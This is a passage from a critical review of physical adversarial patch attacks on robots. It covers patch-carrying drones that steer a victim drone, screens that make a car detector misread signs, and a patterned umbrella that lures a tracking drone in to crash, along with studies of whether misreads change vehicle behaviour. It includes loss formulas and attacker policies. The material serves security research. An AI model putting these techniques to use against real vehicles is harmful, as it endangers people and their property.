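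In the workshop paper, over ten trials with two targets, the hybrid method's loss on the held-back images was 42 percent lower than the joint method's and 4 percent lower than the split method's. In the kidnapping paper, it was only 14 percent and 0.5 percent lower, respectively. It isn't clear why the gap narrowed, because the researchers changed several things between the two papers, including the number of patches, the permitted sizes and the distortions added during training. Fixed optimisation did worst in both papers.

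The random restarts are also slow. The split and hybrid methods took about 30 times as long as the joint method in the workshop paper and about 10 times as long in the kidnapping paper. Hanfeld and colleagues noticed that the restarts found better placements only in the first few rounds. They came to prefer the joint method even though the hybrid method reached a lower loss. Their choice seems right, since the hybrid method's gain was only 14 percent.

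### Faces and targets

The optimisation needs a starting picture. The researchers expected a face to work best because the network detects people, and they tested this in the workshop paper. The table shows the mean loss over ten trials for the best method in each case.

| Starting picture | Mean test loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Face 2 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Face 3 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
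| Random pixels | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| White | 0.099 | 0.065 |

They concluded that starting from a human figure makes the attack stronger, but only the first face stood out. The second did no better than random pixels, and the third was well within the spread between trials. The clearest result is that white paper is a poor starting point. The finished patches didn't look like people, even when they had started as faces.

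If these losses are distances in metres, as the formula implies, the network's position estimates with the patch were within a few centimetres of the attacker's targets. That would be a smaller error than the network makes when locating real people without the patch, which is about 20 centimetres.

The attack became harder as the researchers added false target positions. They tried up to ten. Nine were 1 metre ahead, at the centre, edges and corners of the view, and the tenth was 2 metres straight ahead. A single patch worked well for up to four targets. The loss rose when the targets included positions more than half a metre above or below the camera, because the training images rarely showed people there, which made it hard to get the network to output those positions.

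Targets on one side were also harder. Hanfeld and colleagues attributed this to their images, in which most people stood on the other side. The network itself is unlikely to be the cause, because Palossi and colleagues had randomly mirrored half of its training images to make left and right equally common.

### Sharing the targets among several patches

If one patch doesn't work well for ten targets, the program can split the targets among several patches. It must assign each target to a patch while the patches are still changing. If it always picked the best patch so far, the others would never improve, but averaging the losses would again require every patch to work for every target.

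In the kidnapping paper, Hanfeld and colleagues used a soft minimum, which gives every patch some weight and better patches more. For a given target, patch m with loss L_m gets the weight

w_m = exp(-L_m) / (sum of exp(-L) over all patches)

and the expected loss is the sum of w_m * L_m.

Take two patches with losses of 0.1 and 1.1. The exponentials are about 0.905 and 0.333, and they add up to 1.238. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The expected loss is therefore

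0.73 * 0.1 + 0.27 * 1.1 = 0.37

A plain average would be 0.6, and the better patch alone would give 0.1.

The weights also affect how much improving each patch lowers the expected loss E. A small change in L_m changes E by w_m * (1 - L_m + E) times as much. In the example this factor is about 0.93 for the better patch and 0.07 for the worse one, so a small improvement to the patch that already suits the target lowers E about 13 times as much as the same improvement to the other. If a patch's loss exceeds E by more than 1, the factor is negative, and making the patch worse at that target lowers E. Small early differences between the patches can therefore grow during training until each has its own targets.

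After each search for placements, the split and hybrid methods randomly choose a patch for each target, with better patches more likely to be chosen. An occasional unlikely choice can reveal a good combination that the methods would otherwise have missed.

Three patches gave a much lower loss per target than one, but five were only slightly better than three. One drone can carry up to four patches, so the researchers concluded that a single attacker is enough in most cases.

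### The network that actually flies

The drone runs a quantised version of PULP-Frontnet, whose parameters are rounded to small whole numbers to save memory and power. To find out whether this slight change to the network matters, Hanfeld and colleagues computed patches on both the full-precision and quantised networks, then tested them all on the quantised one. They used one patch, which started as a face.

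| Method | Loss of patches computed on the full-precision network | Loss of patches computed on the quantised network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Joint | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Split | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Hybrid | 0.053 | 0.051 |

For the joint method, the researchers report that computing the patch on the quantised network made it 12 percent more effective. But the difference is 0.006, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.024 across the trials on that network. Quantisation mattered much more for the split method, whose loss was four times as high when the patches were computed on the full-precision network. The joint method did best with both networks, so the hybrid method's advantage in the earlier comparison doesn't hold in general.

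This is the only evidence in the two papers about an attacker with an imperfect copy of the victim's network, and the copy differs only by rounding. Hanfeld and colleagues didn't try a different network trained for the same job. *Training on the Fly* describes further training of PULP-Frontnet aboard a drone, which would leave an attacker with an outdated copy, but no one has tested how this would affect a flying patch.

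### How the attacker decides where to fly

The computation produces a set of printed patches and, for each target, a patch and a placement in the image. The attacking drone still needs a rule that turns a path for the victim into a path for itself. The kidnapping paper calls this rule the attacker policy, and the attack program repeats it throughout the flight:

1. For every target, the program calculates the setpoint that the victim's controller would produce if the network reported exactly that false position.
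2. It compares these setpoints with the place where the victim should go next and picks the closest one. This determines the patch and its placement in the image.
3. It converts the placement into a real position in front of the victim's camera and works out which way the attacker must turn to show the right patch.
4. It adds this relative position to the victim's current position in the room and sends the attacker there.

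Suppose the attacker wants the victim to move 30 centimetres left, and the available targets would send it 50 centimetres left, 50 centimetres right or nowhere. The first target would leave the victim 20 centimetres from the goal and staying put would leave it 30 centimetres away, so the program chooses the first. Once the victim has moved 20 centimetres, only 10 remain, and the program switches to the target that keeps it still. The victim can thus roughly follow a smooth path, even though the attacker has only a few false positions available.

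The policy responds to the victim's position, so it can correct some errors. But it assumes in the first step that every patch works perfectly, and it has no access to the network's actual output. It also ignores the real person, so if the victim starts responding to that person again, the policy can only react after the victim has moved.

### The flights

For the flights, Hanfeld and colleagues computed two patches for five targets and attached one to each side of the attacking drone. The victim was supposed to move from side to side, up to 50 centimetres each way, at a fixed height and forward distance. The researchers measured how far it was from this path in three situations.

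| In the room with the victim | Mean distance from the attacker's path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| The attacking drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Both | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The error was lowest when both the patch and a person were present, falling from 0.47 to 0.34 metres. Part of this improvement was due to the person, whom the attack was meant to override. According to the paper, the person distracted the victim drone in the second half, and their route happened to bring it closer to the planned path.

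That leaves the 18 percent reduction from 0.57 to 0.47 metres, which isn't a clean comparison either. In the flight without an attacker, the victim drone was following a person walking their own route, so a different route would have given a different baseline distance from the attacker's path.

A simpler baseline is a victim that hovers in the middle of the path without reacting to anyone. Its average distance is 25 centimetres if the path runs back and forth at a steady speed, and 0.5 * 2 / pi metres, or about 32 centimetres, if the path follows a sine wave. Both averages are lower than the best result in the table.

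The attack could still have worked, because a victim that copied the sine wave perfectly, but a little less than a fifth of a cycle late, would also be 34 centimetres away on average. The mean error can't distinguish a victim that follows with a delay from one that barely responds. The researchers' video is better evidence, since it shows the victim moving along with the attacker. A plot of the two drones' sideways positions over time, or the correlation between them, would have supported the claim better than the mean error.

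PULP-Frontnet is also imprecise when nobody attacks it. In Palossi and colleagues' flights, a drone using the best version had a median position error of 41 centimetres while following a person. The error was 26 centimetres even when a motion-capture system supplied the person's true position. These flights followed a harder route with turns, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that no attacker working through this network could have kept the victim within a few centimetres of a path.

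Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the high errors to drag on the printed sheet. This is plausible, because an attacker slowed by drag arrives late and shows the patch in the wrong part of the image. But the flights don't distinguish this cause from other possible ones. The print may have looked different under the room's lights, or the network may have reported the intended false position while the victim was slow to respond. The study gives only the victim's position, and a record of the network's output during the flights would have helped to tell these causes apart.

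### How much control the attacker had

Both papers use the phrase "full control", but the flights support a narrower claim. The workshop paper uses it partly to predict what the attacking drone would ultimately be able to do, but the kidnapping paper also presents the method as giving a real-world attacker full control over the victim.

In flight, Hanfeld and colleagues varied the planned path only from side to side. Their 2022 poster had listed control in all three directions as a goal, and the computed targets do cover different heights. Height is probably the hardest direction to control, given how much the loss rose for targets far above or below the camera.

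The attacker also had to know the network's parameters to compute the patches, the camera's properties to place them, and the victim's steering rule to predict its setpoints. The researchers knew all of this because they had programmed the victim. An outsider could download the network but would have to work out the rest, perhaps by buying the same model of drone.

The attacker must also know where both drones are, which is harder. *flying_adversarial_patch*, the code published by the group's laboratory, IMRCLab, takes the positions from either a motion-capture system or a less accurate motion sensor on each drone. Either way, the researchers control the equipment that supplies the victim's position. A hostile drone would have to measure that position from outside, most likely with its own camera, and any error would shift the patch in the victim's image. With the same illustrative camera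 as before, an error of 10 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre shifts the patch by 11 percent of the image's width.

The start of each flight also favoured the attacker. According to IMRCLab's instructions, the attack program launches both drones and moves them to their starting positions, with the attacker already in the victim's view. A person switches on the victim's network only after that. The attacker therefore never had to approach a drone that was already following someone and draw it away, as it would in a real kidnapping.

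Another weakness is that the kidnapping paper gives one mean for each situation without the number of flights it covers. It also sets no threshold for success, so it has no attack success rate to compare with other work. By contrast, Xie and colleagues later tested three commercial drones in ten flights each, although a person carried their patterned umbrella.

Even so, the patch drew the victim away from the person it was supposed to follow. The code also includes a second path that leads the victim into a net, and the video ends with that capture. If a kidnapper's aim is to get a drone into a net or out of its owner's sight, an error of 30 or 40 centimetres along the way might not matter, as long as the victim keeps following the patch.

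### Later work by the group

The kidnapping paper proposes using a team of attacking drones, each showing its own patches. This would get around the limit of four patches per drone, but the attackers would have to avoid blocking each other or appearing in the same image at the wrong moment.

The group has since turned to vehicles more generally. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute for machine learning and data management, lists a November 2026 paper by Hanfeld, Imgrund, Weißberg, Eisenhofer, Hönig and Rieck, *Controlling Autonomous Vehicles using Continuous Adversarial Patches*. The title suggests a patch that can vary smoothly, which would be a change from the 2023 attacker, which could switch patterns only by turning around to show its other side.

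## 2023 to 2024: a robot car with a screen makes another misread road signs

The drone in the kidnapping flights made its victim misjudge where a person was, whereas Chahe and colleagues made another robot misread road signs. They tested the attack with two small robot cars at a model road junction. They released a first version of the paper in December 2023 and presented the final version at Robotics: Science and Systems in Delft in July 2024.

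The two cars approach the junction on crossing roads at about the same time, and the signs require the attacker to give way. A seven-inch screen on the attacker's side shows a coloured pattern that makes the victim's object detector label the sign ahead of it as a stop sign. If the victim stops, the attacker can cross first. The researchers tried this with "go straight", "turn" and "pedestrian crossing" signs. The paper's first version also had the attacker merge into the victim's lane, but the final version dropped that scenario.

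The attacker had white-box access to the detector, a YOLOv5 network that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 1,800 images of their model signs and cars. The attacker did not receive the victim's live camera images, so it had to locate the victim and the sign with its own LiDAR.

### Why a patch can affect a sign it doesn't touch

YOLO detectors run the whole image through the network once. The network produces an output for each possible box, and after many layers that output depends on pixels from all over the image. This usually helps because an object's surroundings are a good clue to what it is.

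Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, measured how far an attacker can exploit this. They pasted a patch into the top left corner of photographs, covering less than 6 percent of the image and none of the objects they wanted to hide. YOLOv2's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how completely and correctly a detector finds objects, fell from 76.9 to 56.2. In a related test, white patches and random noise had no such effect. The damage varied widely by type of object, with the score for aeroplanes falling from 79 to 30 while the score for dining tables barely moved.

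Their best evidence for the cause came from changing a detector's later layers so that they could no longer combine information from neighbouring positions. The patch then had no effect, but the score was only about 60 even without an attack. A milder remedy penalised the network during training for relying on pixels outside an object's box. This left the normal score almost unchanged at 76.1 and raised the score under attack to 64.8, so a detector can give up some of this dependence with little loss in its normal score, but apparently not all of it.

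Those tests were digital. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, printed a patch on ordinary paper and put it in front of a webcam, where it stopped YOLOv3 from detecting other objects in view. The patch had less effect on objects farther from it. A patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to suppress distant detections, and even then some confident detections remained.

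Lee and Kolter also explain why an earlier method, DPatch, did poorly once they restricted it to colours that an image can contain. DPatch optimises the patch so that the detector reports an object at the patch's location. The detector often did so with high confidence but still detected everything else, as Brown and colleagues had expected. An attacker who wants to change how the detector reads a sign elsewhere in the image therefore has to optimise the patch to change the detector's output at that sign.

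### What the program maximises

Chahe and colleagues wanted a particular wrong label in a particular place. Their program adjusts the patch to increase

O = average of ( P(stop) * objectness * IoU )

P(stop) is a box's score for the stop-sign class. The program raises the product to produce a false sign, whereas Hoory and colleagues had lowered a similar product of class score and objectness to hide a car.

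IoU, or intersection over union, measures how well the false box matches the real sign's box. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both are 40 pixels square and the false one is 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 * 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a stop-sign probability of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.8, the false box scores 0.9 * 0.8 * 0.6 = 0.43. A stop sign detected on the attacker's screen would score zero, even with much higher confidence, because its box doesn't overlap the real sign's.

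The program takes the average over only a few boxes, the ones that overlap the real sign and have the highest stop-sign confidence.

The position of the false detection matters because the victim may check its camera against its LiDAR. If the false stop sign appeared on the screen, the LiDAR points in that direction would come from the side of a moving car, and the victim could reject the detection. A false label on the real sign passes this check because LiDAR finds a sign-sized object where the camera detects one, and it measures the object's position but not the symbol on it.

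However, the paper reports only the detector's results on camera images. It gives no results for the LiDAR check and does not compare these patches with ones computed without the IoU term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

### A patch for each range of distances

As the cars move, the sign and the screen change size and position in the victim's image. Using heatmaps, Chahe and colleagues found that the image regions that most influenced the detector shifted as the objects moved. A patch that works from far away may therefore fail close up.

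To prepare for this, the researchers drove the cars through the scene and recorded camera images and LiDAR positions together. The screen showed plain blue during these runs so that they could find its corners in every image and later paste trial patches there at the right angle.

They then used k-means clustering, which groups similar data points, to sort the images into near, middle and far groups based on the victim's distances from the attacker and the sign. The program computed one patch for each group and, for comparison, a single patch for all the images. During an attack, the screen shows the patch for the victim's current distance.

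Each group's patch improved faster in training than the single patch did, which is unsurprising since each had to work on a narrower range of images.

### How the screen looks to a camera

A screen changes a picture's colours and contrast, and the camera that films it changes them again. To allow for this, the researchers trained a small network called SIT-Net (Screen Image Transformation Network). They showed patch-like images on the screen and filmed them, then cropped and straightened the results to line up with the originals. SIT-Net, which has only two convolutional layers, learned to turn each original into its filmed version by reducing

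error = MSE + 0.02 * perceptual + 0.01 * TV

MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the predicted and filmed images. The perceptual term compares features that a ready-made image network extracts from the two images. TV is the smoothness term that Hoory and colleagues also used.

While computing a patch, the program passes it through SIT-Net before pasting it into a camera image, so the final patch will work after the screen and camera alter it.

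Without SIT-Net, the patches still worked when the researchers pasted them into images digitally, but their success rate on the real screen fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the attack needs some correction for the screen, but weaker evidence that the correction needs to be a learned network, because the paper doesn't compare SIT-Net with a simpler method, such as randomly varying the patch's brightness and contrast during training.

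Other attacks use the same idea. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) attaches a transparent display to the victim's camera and fits a similar correction from pairs of displayed and captured images. *TRAP* (2026), which uses printed patches against robots that follow written instructions, trains a small network on a colour chart and a photograph of its printout.

This kind of correction may not work if the lighting changes. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a network trained on only 23 images to reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp made large errors. This suggested that changing the colours alone doesn't fully capture how the lamp affects a scene, though a larger training set might have helped.

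### The results

Chahe and colleagues evaluated about 1,000 frames for each sign. They counted a frame as a success if the detector reported a stop sign instead of the real sign, with confidence above 0.5.

| Real sign | Patches switched by distance | One patch on the screen | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
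| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

The last column rules out the possibility that the detector simply tends to report stop signs. But even the best attack failed in 60 percent of frames.

Switching patches helped with all three signs, but the gain was 9.9 percentage points for "go straight" and only 2.8 for the pedestrian sign. A gap of 2.8 points could easily be chance even if each method had its own 1,000 independent frames. Successive video frames look much alike, so the real uncertainty is larger. Most of the attack's success came from showing a suitable patch on a screen rather than from switching between patches.

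The printed patches did far worse, which the researchers blame on the printer's limited range of colours. That may be part of the reason, but Lee and Kolter had shown that printed patches can work. The screen patches also used SIT-Net, and the paper describes no equivalent for the printer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an attacker robot needs a screen.

The first version of the paper has a smaller table that the final version leaves out. The table separates frames whose background resembled the training images from frames with a new background.

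| Real sign | Switched patches, similar background | Switched patches, new background | One patch, similar background | One patch, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 28.8% | 4.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Turn | 47.5% | 5.1% | 32.8% | 2.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 41.0% | 5.0% | 40.8% | 7.0% |

These rates come from only 59 to 61 frames per sign with similar backgrounds and 98 or 99 with new ones, so a 5 percent rate with new backgrounds is about five frames. Even so, the drop is too large and consistent to dismiss. The patches seem to have depended heavily on the room where the researchers collected their images. This makes sense for a patch that works through context, since the rest of the scene is part of that context.

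The final experiments also included both kinds of background, but the paper combines them into one rate per sign and doesn't give the proportions. The mix of backgrounds can't be the only change between the versions, because the final 39.9 percent for "go straight" is higher than both of the earlier figures. That sign also went from the hardest of the three to attack to the easiest, so the results don't reliably show which sign is most vulnerable.

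An attacker might expect roughly the higher rates after rehearsing at the junction, but probably the lower ones when meeting the victim somewhere new.

### Other detectors, daylight and full-size cars

All of these numbers come from one detector, and the attacker had a copy of it. Chahe and colleagues didn't test whether their patches also work on other detectors. Hoory and colleagues' screen patches mostly didn't transfer, and transfer to commercial cars is even harder. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published methods for hiding signs on four car models without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, source network and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, so transfer to a commercial car is possible but hard to predict.

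The researchers also tested their robot cars outdoors, using patches they had computed indoors. They report that the attack still worked at various times of day but worked less well in very harsh light. They plot the successful frames by distance but give no success rate, so it isn't clear how much daylight weakened the attack.

Size is another obstacle. A seven-inch screen is about 15 centimetres wide, and to look equally large from ten times the distance it would have to be 1.5 metres wide. A screen that wide would fit on the side of a van, but a bright one would be easy to notice.

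No one appears to have repeated the junction experiment with full-size vehicles. The closest later test, *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025), used fixed printed patches up to 80 centimetres wide, placed under traffic lights. A self-driving research car drove towards them on a closed test site. The patches were designed, again with white-box access, to make the car's software read a red light as green.

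The attack sometimes worked, and the car then continued through the red light without slowing. It worked best at medium distances. Within 7 metres, the software sometimes recovered the correct colour, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. The software always recovered the correct colour within 2 metres, but by then the car could only stop beyond the line. The patch barely lowered the software's confidence under a bright, clear sky, and it worked inconsistently under cloud. The researchers don't give a success rate for these drives.

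This car also compared each detected light's position with a stored map. False lights in the wrong place had no effect, as Chahe and colleagues' reasoning would predict. But the map check allowed a small error, and adding a term to the patch computation to keep the box in place did not produce successful attacks. With a mobile traffic light, patches computed with that term suppressed the red light without producing a green one, so a term that helps in digital images can evidently make an attack less effective on the road.

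At junctions with several lights for the same lane, the car also let an unaffected light override the one with the patch, a defence that isn't available with a single model sign.

### From misread frames to a stopped car

Chahe and colleagues published a video of the two cars but did not count how often the victim stopped or how often the attacker crossed first.

The success rate per frame can't replace that count. If frames were independent, then at the lowest rate, 18 percent, the chance of fooling a car that stops after a single stop-sign reading would be 1 - 0.82^10, or about 86 percent, within ten frames. If the car needed five such readings in a row, the chance for any given five frames would be 0.18^5, or about 0.02 percent. Real misreadings come in clusters, which would make the first figure lower and the second higher.

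Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly behave more like the first car. Once they detect a sign, they store its type and position until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system might store it, whereas a false sign only has to be detected once. This favours an attack like Chahe and colleagues', although it isn't clear what would happen if the car had already stored the real sign.

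Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) did count stops in *Dynamic Deception*, which used a simulator. They replaced the stop sign at a junction with pedestrians whose T-shirts showed a red flower containing an adversarial pattern. They computed the pattern on YOLOv5 and used it against SimLingo, a driving program with a different design. In one version, two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and walked beside the road at about the car's speed, so that the halves lined up in the car's camera view.

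The car made a full stop for a supposed stop sign in 5 of 10 runs with the two walkers. It never did so when they stood still or when one pedestrian wore the whole picture. The single pedestrian had no effect partly because the flower was too small. The car did stop when the researchers enlarged the figure until the flower was as big as a stop sign.

The comparison runs weaken the evidence that the pattern itself stopped the car. Two walkers with an ordinary picture of the flower stopped it in 3 of 10 runs, and two with plain shirts stopped it once. Ten runs are too few to distinguish the pattern's 5 stops from 3, or even reliably from 1. The evidence that movement matters is stronger, because the car stopped at least once in every version with two walkers and never when the pair stood still.

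When a single motionless pedestrian wore the adversarial flower, SimLingo reported a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 times when the pedestrian wore a plain shirt and 6 when nobody was there. Even so, the car didn't make a full stop for a supposed stop sign in any of those runs.

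## 2017 to 2026: whether misread images change what a robot does

A robot's software rarely acts on a single image, so a pattern can fool the network many times without changing where the robot goes, as the motionless pedestrian's T-shirt did. Sceptics have used this since 2017 to argue that physical attacks matter much less than published success rates suggest.

### The sceptical case

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, described a car approaching an altered stop sign. The car's camera records the sign from many distances and angles, but the attacker has computed the pattern for one view. At other distances the pattern's fine details blur or change, and the detector reads the sign correctly. A simple majority vote over recent frames would then outweigh the few misreadings. The researchers also expected attacks to be weak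 at long range, so the vote would begin with many correct readings.

Researchers altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, the detector found signs altered by the most effective method 45 percent as often as unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found them 96 percent as often. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. On one drive, it reported a sports ball in two frames, which the researchers suspected was an ordinary error, and the stop sign in all the others.

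The printed signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because at 1.5 metres the detector found only 28 percent of the unaltered signs, which left few for an attack to hide. One pattern, computed on a separate network that classifies signs, fooled the detector more often at 1.5 metres than at half a metre, apparently because its details were coarser. Distance therefore doesn't always weaken a pattern, and each pattern works best at a particular distance. The researchers also computed each pattern for a single photograph, without the random changes in size and angle that Athalye and colleagues introduced the same year.

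Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works in most viewing conditions. Three of them soon gave a partial answer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They fooled two detectors with patterns that worked across video sequences, though only with large changes to the image. They also made physical objects that fooled detectors.

The argument about distance assumes that the pattern stays still while the victim approaches. A carrier travelling with the victim can hold the distance at which its pattern works best, so the pattern needs to work at only one apparent size. This answers much of the objection about distance, but not the second objection, that the victim's software can take a vote.

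### Signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested stronger patterns on a complete driving system. They printed full-size stop signs for five published combinations of attack and detector, then filmed each sign from the road at 4 to 45 metres to measure the share of frames in which the detector found it in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards an ordinary stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured shares. A tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers used the remaining detections to drive the car.

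The attacks hid the sign in 5 to 71 percent of frames, averaged over the nine bands. The car still stopped in time in every run, with ten runs per attack at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

Even the 71 percent figure overstates the attack's effect. It comes from YOLOv2, which couldn't detect a clean sign beyond 20 metres either. Averaged over the same nine bands, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign about 66 percent of the time, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points.

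The tracker explains most of the other failures. It follows two rules:

- It starts a track when the detector finds an object in H frames in a row.
- It deletes the track when the detector misses the object in R frames in a row.

In between, the planner treats the sign as present even if the detector has just missed it. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, Autoware uses 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40. To make the car overrun the line, the attacker must ensure that no track exists when the car reaches its minimum braking distance. Hiding the sign only after that is too late because the car is already braking.

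At 30 miles per hour, the minimum braking distance was about 15 metres. One attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 53 percent of frames, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames. The car crosses those 5 metres in seven or eight frames, assuming a camera that takes 20 frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in six frames in a row is 0.096^6, or less than one in a million.

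Wang and colleagues then changed how attackers compute the pattern. They trained it only on the distances that matter, from the minimum braking distance out to the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign. They also corrected the mix of sizes. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally, but a sign grows slowly in the image when it is far away and quickly when it is near. At a constant speed v, the number of frames in which the sign has a size of about s pixels is proportional to

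rate * L * f / (v * s^2)

where "rate" is the camera's frames per second, L is the sign's width and f is the focal length. The camera therefore records four times as many frames of a sign about 40 pixels wide as of one about 80 pixels wide.

With both changes, the car overran the line in about 70 percent of runs on average, up from none. The patterns still required white-box access, and the result depended heavily on speed. Against YOLOv5, the redesigned sign worked in all ten runs at 35 miles per hour but in only one of ten at 25, and that one success needed an extra smoothing term. A slow car can brake late, so the pattern has to keep working close up, where it is weakest.

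The original attacks weren't always harmless either. A published T-shirt pattern, used without any redesign, hid a pedestrian well enough for the simulated car to hit them in about 47 percent of runs. One of the original sign attacks also began to work when the researchers used Autoware's tracking rules and limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared. At 35 miles per hour, or 15.6 metres per second, the stopping distance is then

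15.6^2 / (2 * 3.4) = 36 metres

and the car overran the line in half of the runs. With harder braking, at 6 metres per second squared, it needed only about 20 metres and always stopped in time.

The zero in the main experiment therefore applies to particular brakes, tracking rules and signs. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), an earlier study of tracking, concludes that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully made ones.

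### Scattered and clustered errors

Wang and colleagues deleted each detection independently, as if by tossing a weighted coin. This assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a detector misreads 40 percent of frames, about the best rate in the junction experiment with the robot cars, and a planner reacts only to five misreadings in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance for any given five frames is

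0.4^5 = 0.01

or about 1 percent. The chance over a whole approach is much higher, because there are many places where such a run could begin. In 100 frames, or five seconds at 20 frames a second, the chance of at least one run of five is about 46 percent.

Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same distance, light and background. Suppose the overall rate stays at 40 percent, but each misreading has a 90 percent chance of leading to another in the next frame. The chance for any given five frames is now

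0.4 * 0.9^4 = 0.26

which is about 26 times as high. Lu and colleagues noticed this difference in their own tests, where the detector's ordinary errors were fairly random and the errors due to a pattern were consistent. The simulated car may therefore have had an easier task than a real one, since independent deletions rarely produce long gaps.

An attack can also fail because its successes cluster at the wrong distance. The original sign for YOLOv5 went undetected in 96 percent of frames at 30 to 35 metres, but in only 0.3 percent at 15 to 20 metres. Nearly all of its successes came while the car still had plenty of room to stop. A pattern with a much lower average success rate could be more dangerous if its successes came just before the car had to brake.

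Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, that a tracker can help the attacker as well as the victim. If the tracker starts following a false object, it can continue to do so through frames in which the attack fails.

The researchers demonstrated a different weakness on recorded driving data by changing the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and deleted the car's track, including its movement history. The prediction program then had too little data to work out where the vehicle was going. Because the researchers inserted the wrong labels digitally, the test shows what a successful patch could do to a tracker, but not that a patch can produce those labels on demand.

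### Two walkers in step with a car

In the flower T-shirt experiment, run in the CARLA simulator, the number of misreadings was a poor predictor of the car's behaviour. The two walkers stopped the car in half of the runs and the standing pair never did, even though SimLingo reported more stop signs per run for the standing pair (about 26, compared with 22 for the walkers).

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walkers succeeded because they stayed in view. The car received repeated cues to slow down, so it was already moving slowly when it reached the junction. The walkers may also have been harder to recognise as people, since SimLingo reported pedestrians fewer than 2 times per run when the pair moved and about 8 times when they stood still.

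The researchers tried seven combinations of shirts on the pairs, including plain ones. Across all seven, the moving pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs and the standing pairs in 0 of 70, so movement mattered.

The evidence that the two halves worked as one picture is weaker. The car stopped in 5 of 10 runs when the two walkers wore the full pattern between them, in 3 of 10 when one walker wore just the left half, and in 2 of 10 when one wore just the right. Chance could easily explain why the full pattern did better.

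Two carriers can show a picture too large for either to carry alone. A single T-shirt was too small, and a small drone can't lift a large sheet. But the two halves line up from only one viewpoint. In the simulation, one walker had to stay slightly behind the other to close the gap between the halves in the car's camera image. The program also set the walkers' speed from the car's exact speed, which physical robots would have to measure.

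The walkers could keep up with the car only on a road where it drove slowly, whereas a pair of wheeled robots could match a faster car for longer. However, no robots carried patterns in this study, and no one appears to have tried the split picture outside a simulator.

The result also comes from one driving program, SimLingo, which was the only one of the 27 programs the researchers checked that responded properly to real stop signs. A car that ignores real stop signs would presumably ignore false ones too.

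### A shrinking box that pulls a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, a patterned umbrella leads more directly from a wrong box to a wrong movement. The tracker on a drone that follows a person starts with a reference image of that person and puts a box around the best match in each new frame. When the person hides behind the open umbrella, the tracker puts its box on a small part of the printed pattern. Because the box has shrunk, the drone flies forward until the box is back to its original size.

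Xie and colleagues used the pinhole relation to work out where the drone would stop:

final distance = (U / H) * r * starting distance

U is the umbrella's size, H is the person's, and r is the fraction of the umbrella's length that the box covers. Take an umbrella 1.2 metres across, a person 1.8 metres tall and a drone that starts 12 metres away. If the box covers half the umbrella, the drone stops at

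(1.2 / 1.8) * 0.5 * 12 = 4 metres

because the box there is as large in the image as the person was at the start.

A box that always covers the same part of the umbrella can therefore bring the drone closer but not make it crash. To cause a crash, the box must keep shrinking as the drone approaches. The researchers simulated a series of closer and closer views and computed one pattern to work in all of them, with a smaller target box at each stage. A nearby camera records finer details, which can produce a smaller box. This attack therefore benefits from the change of view that Lu and colleagues expected to defeat an attack.

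The researchers tested six printed patterns on four tracking networks, with white-box access. They call the test closed-loop, but the drone didn't fly. An operator carried it towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres and set three criteria for success:

- 9 metres, within range of a net gun
- 6 metres, within range of the projector attack by Zhou and colleagues
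- 0.5 metres, close enough to crash

Every pattern met the 9-metre criterion in every trial, but some trials started within 9 metres, so the half-metre results are much more informative. The two patterns designed for a shrinking box met the half-metre criterion from all seven starting distances, and the other four never met it.

This is strong evidence that the design works, at least in the place and with the person the researchers used for training. They carried the drone by hand, so the test didn't account for its momentum, speed limits or any safety checks in its flight software.

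Each commercial drone made ten flights, and the researchers had no access to its software. The table gives the share of flights that ended within each distance.

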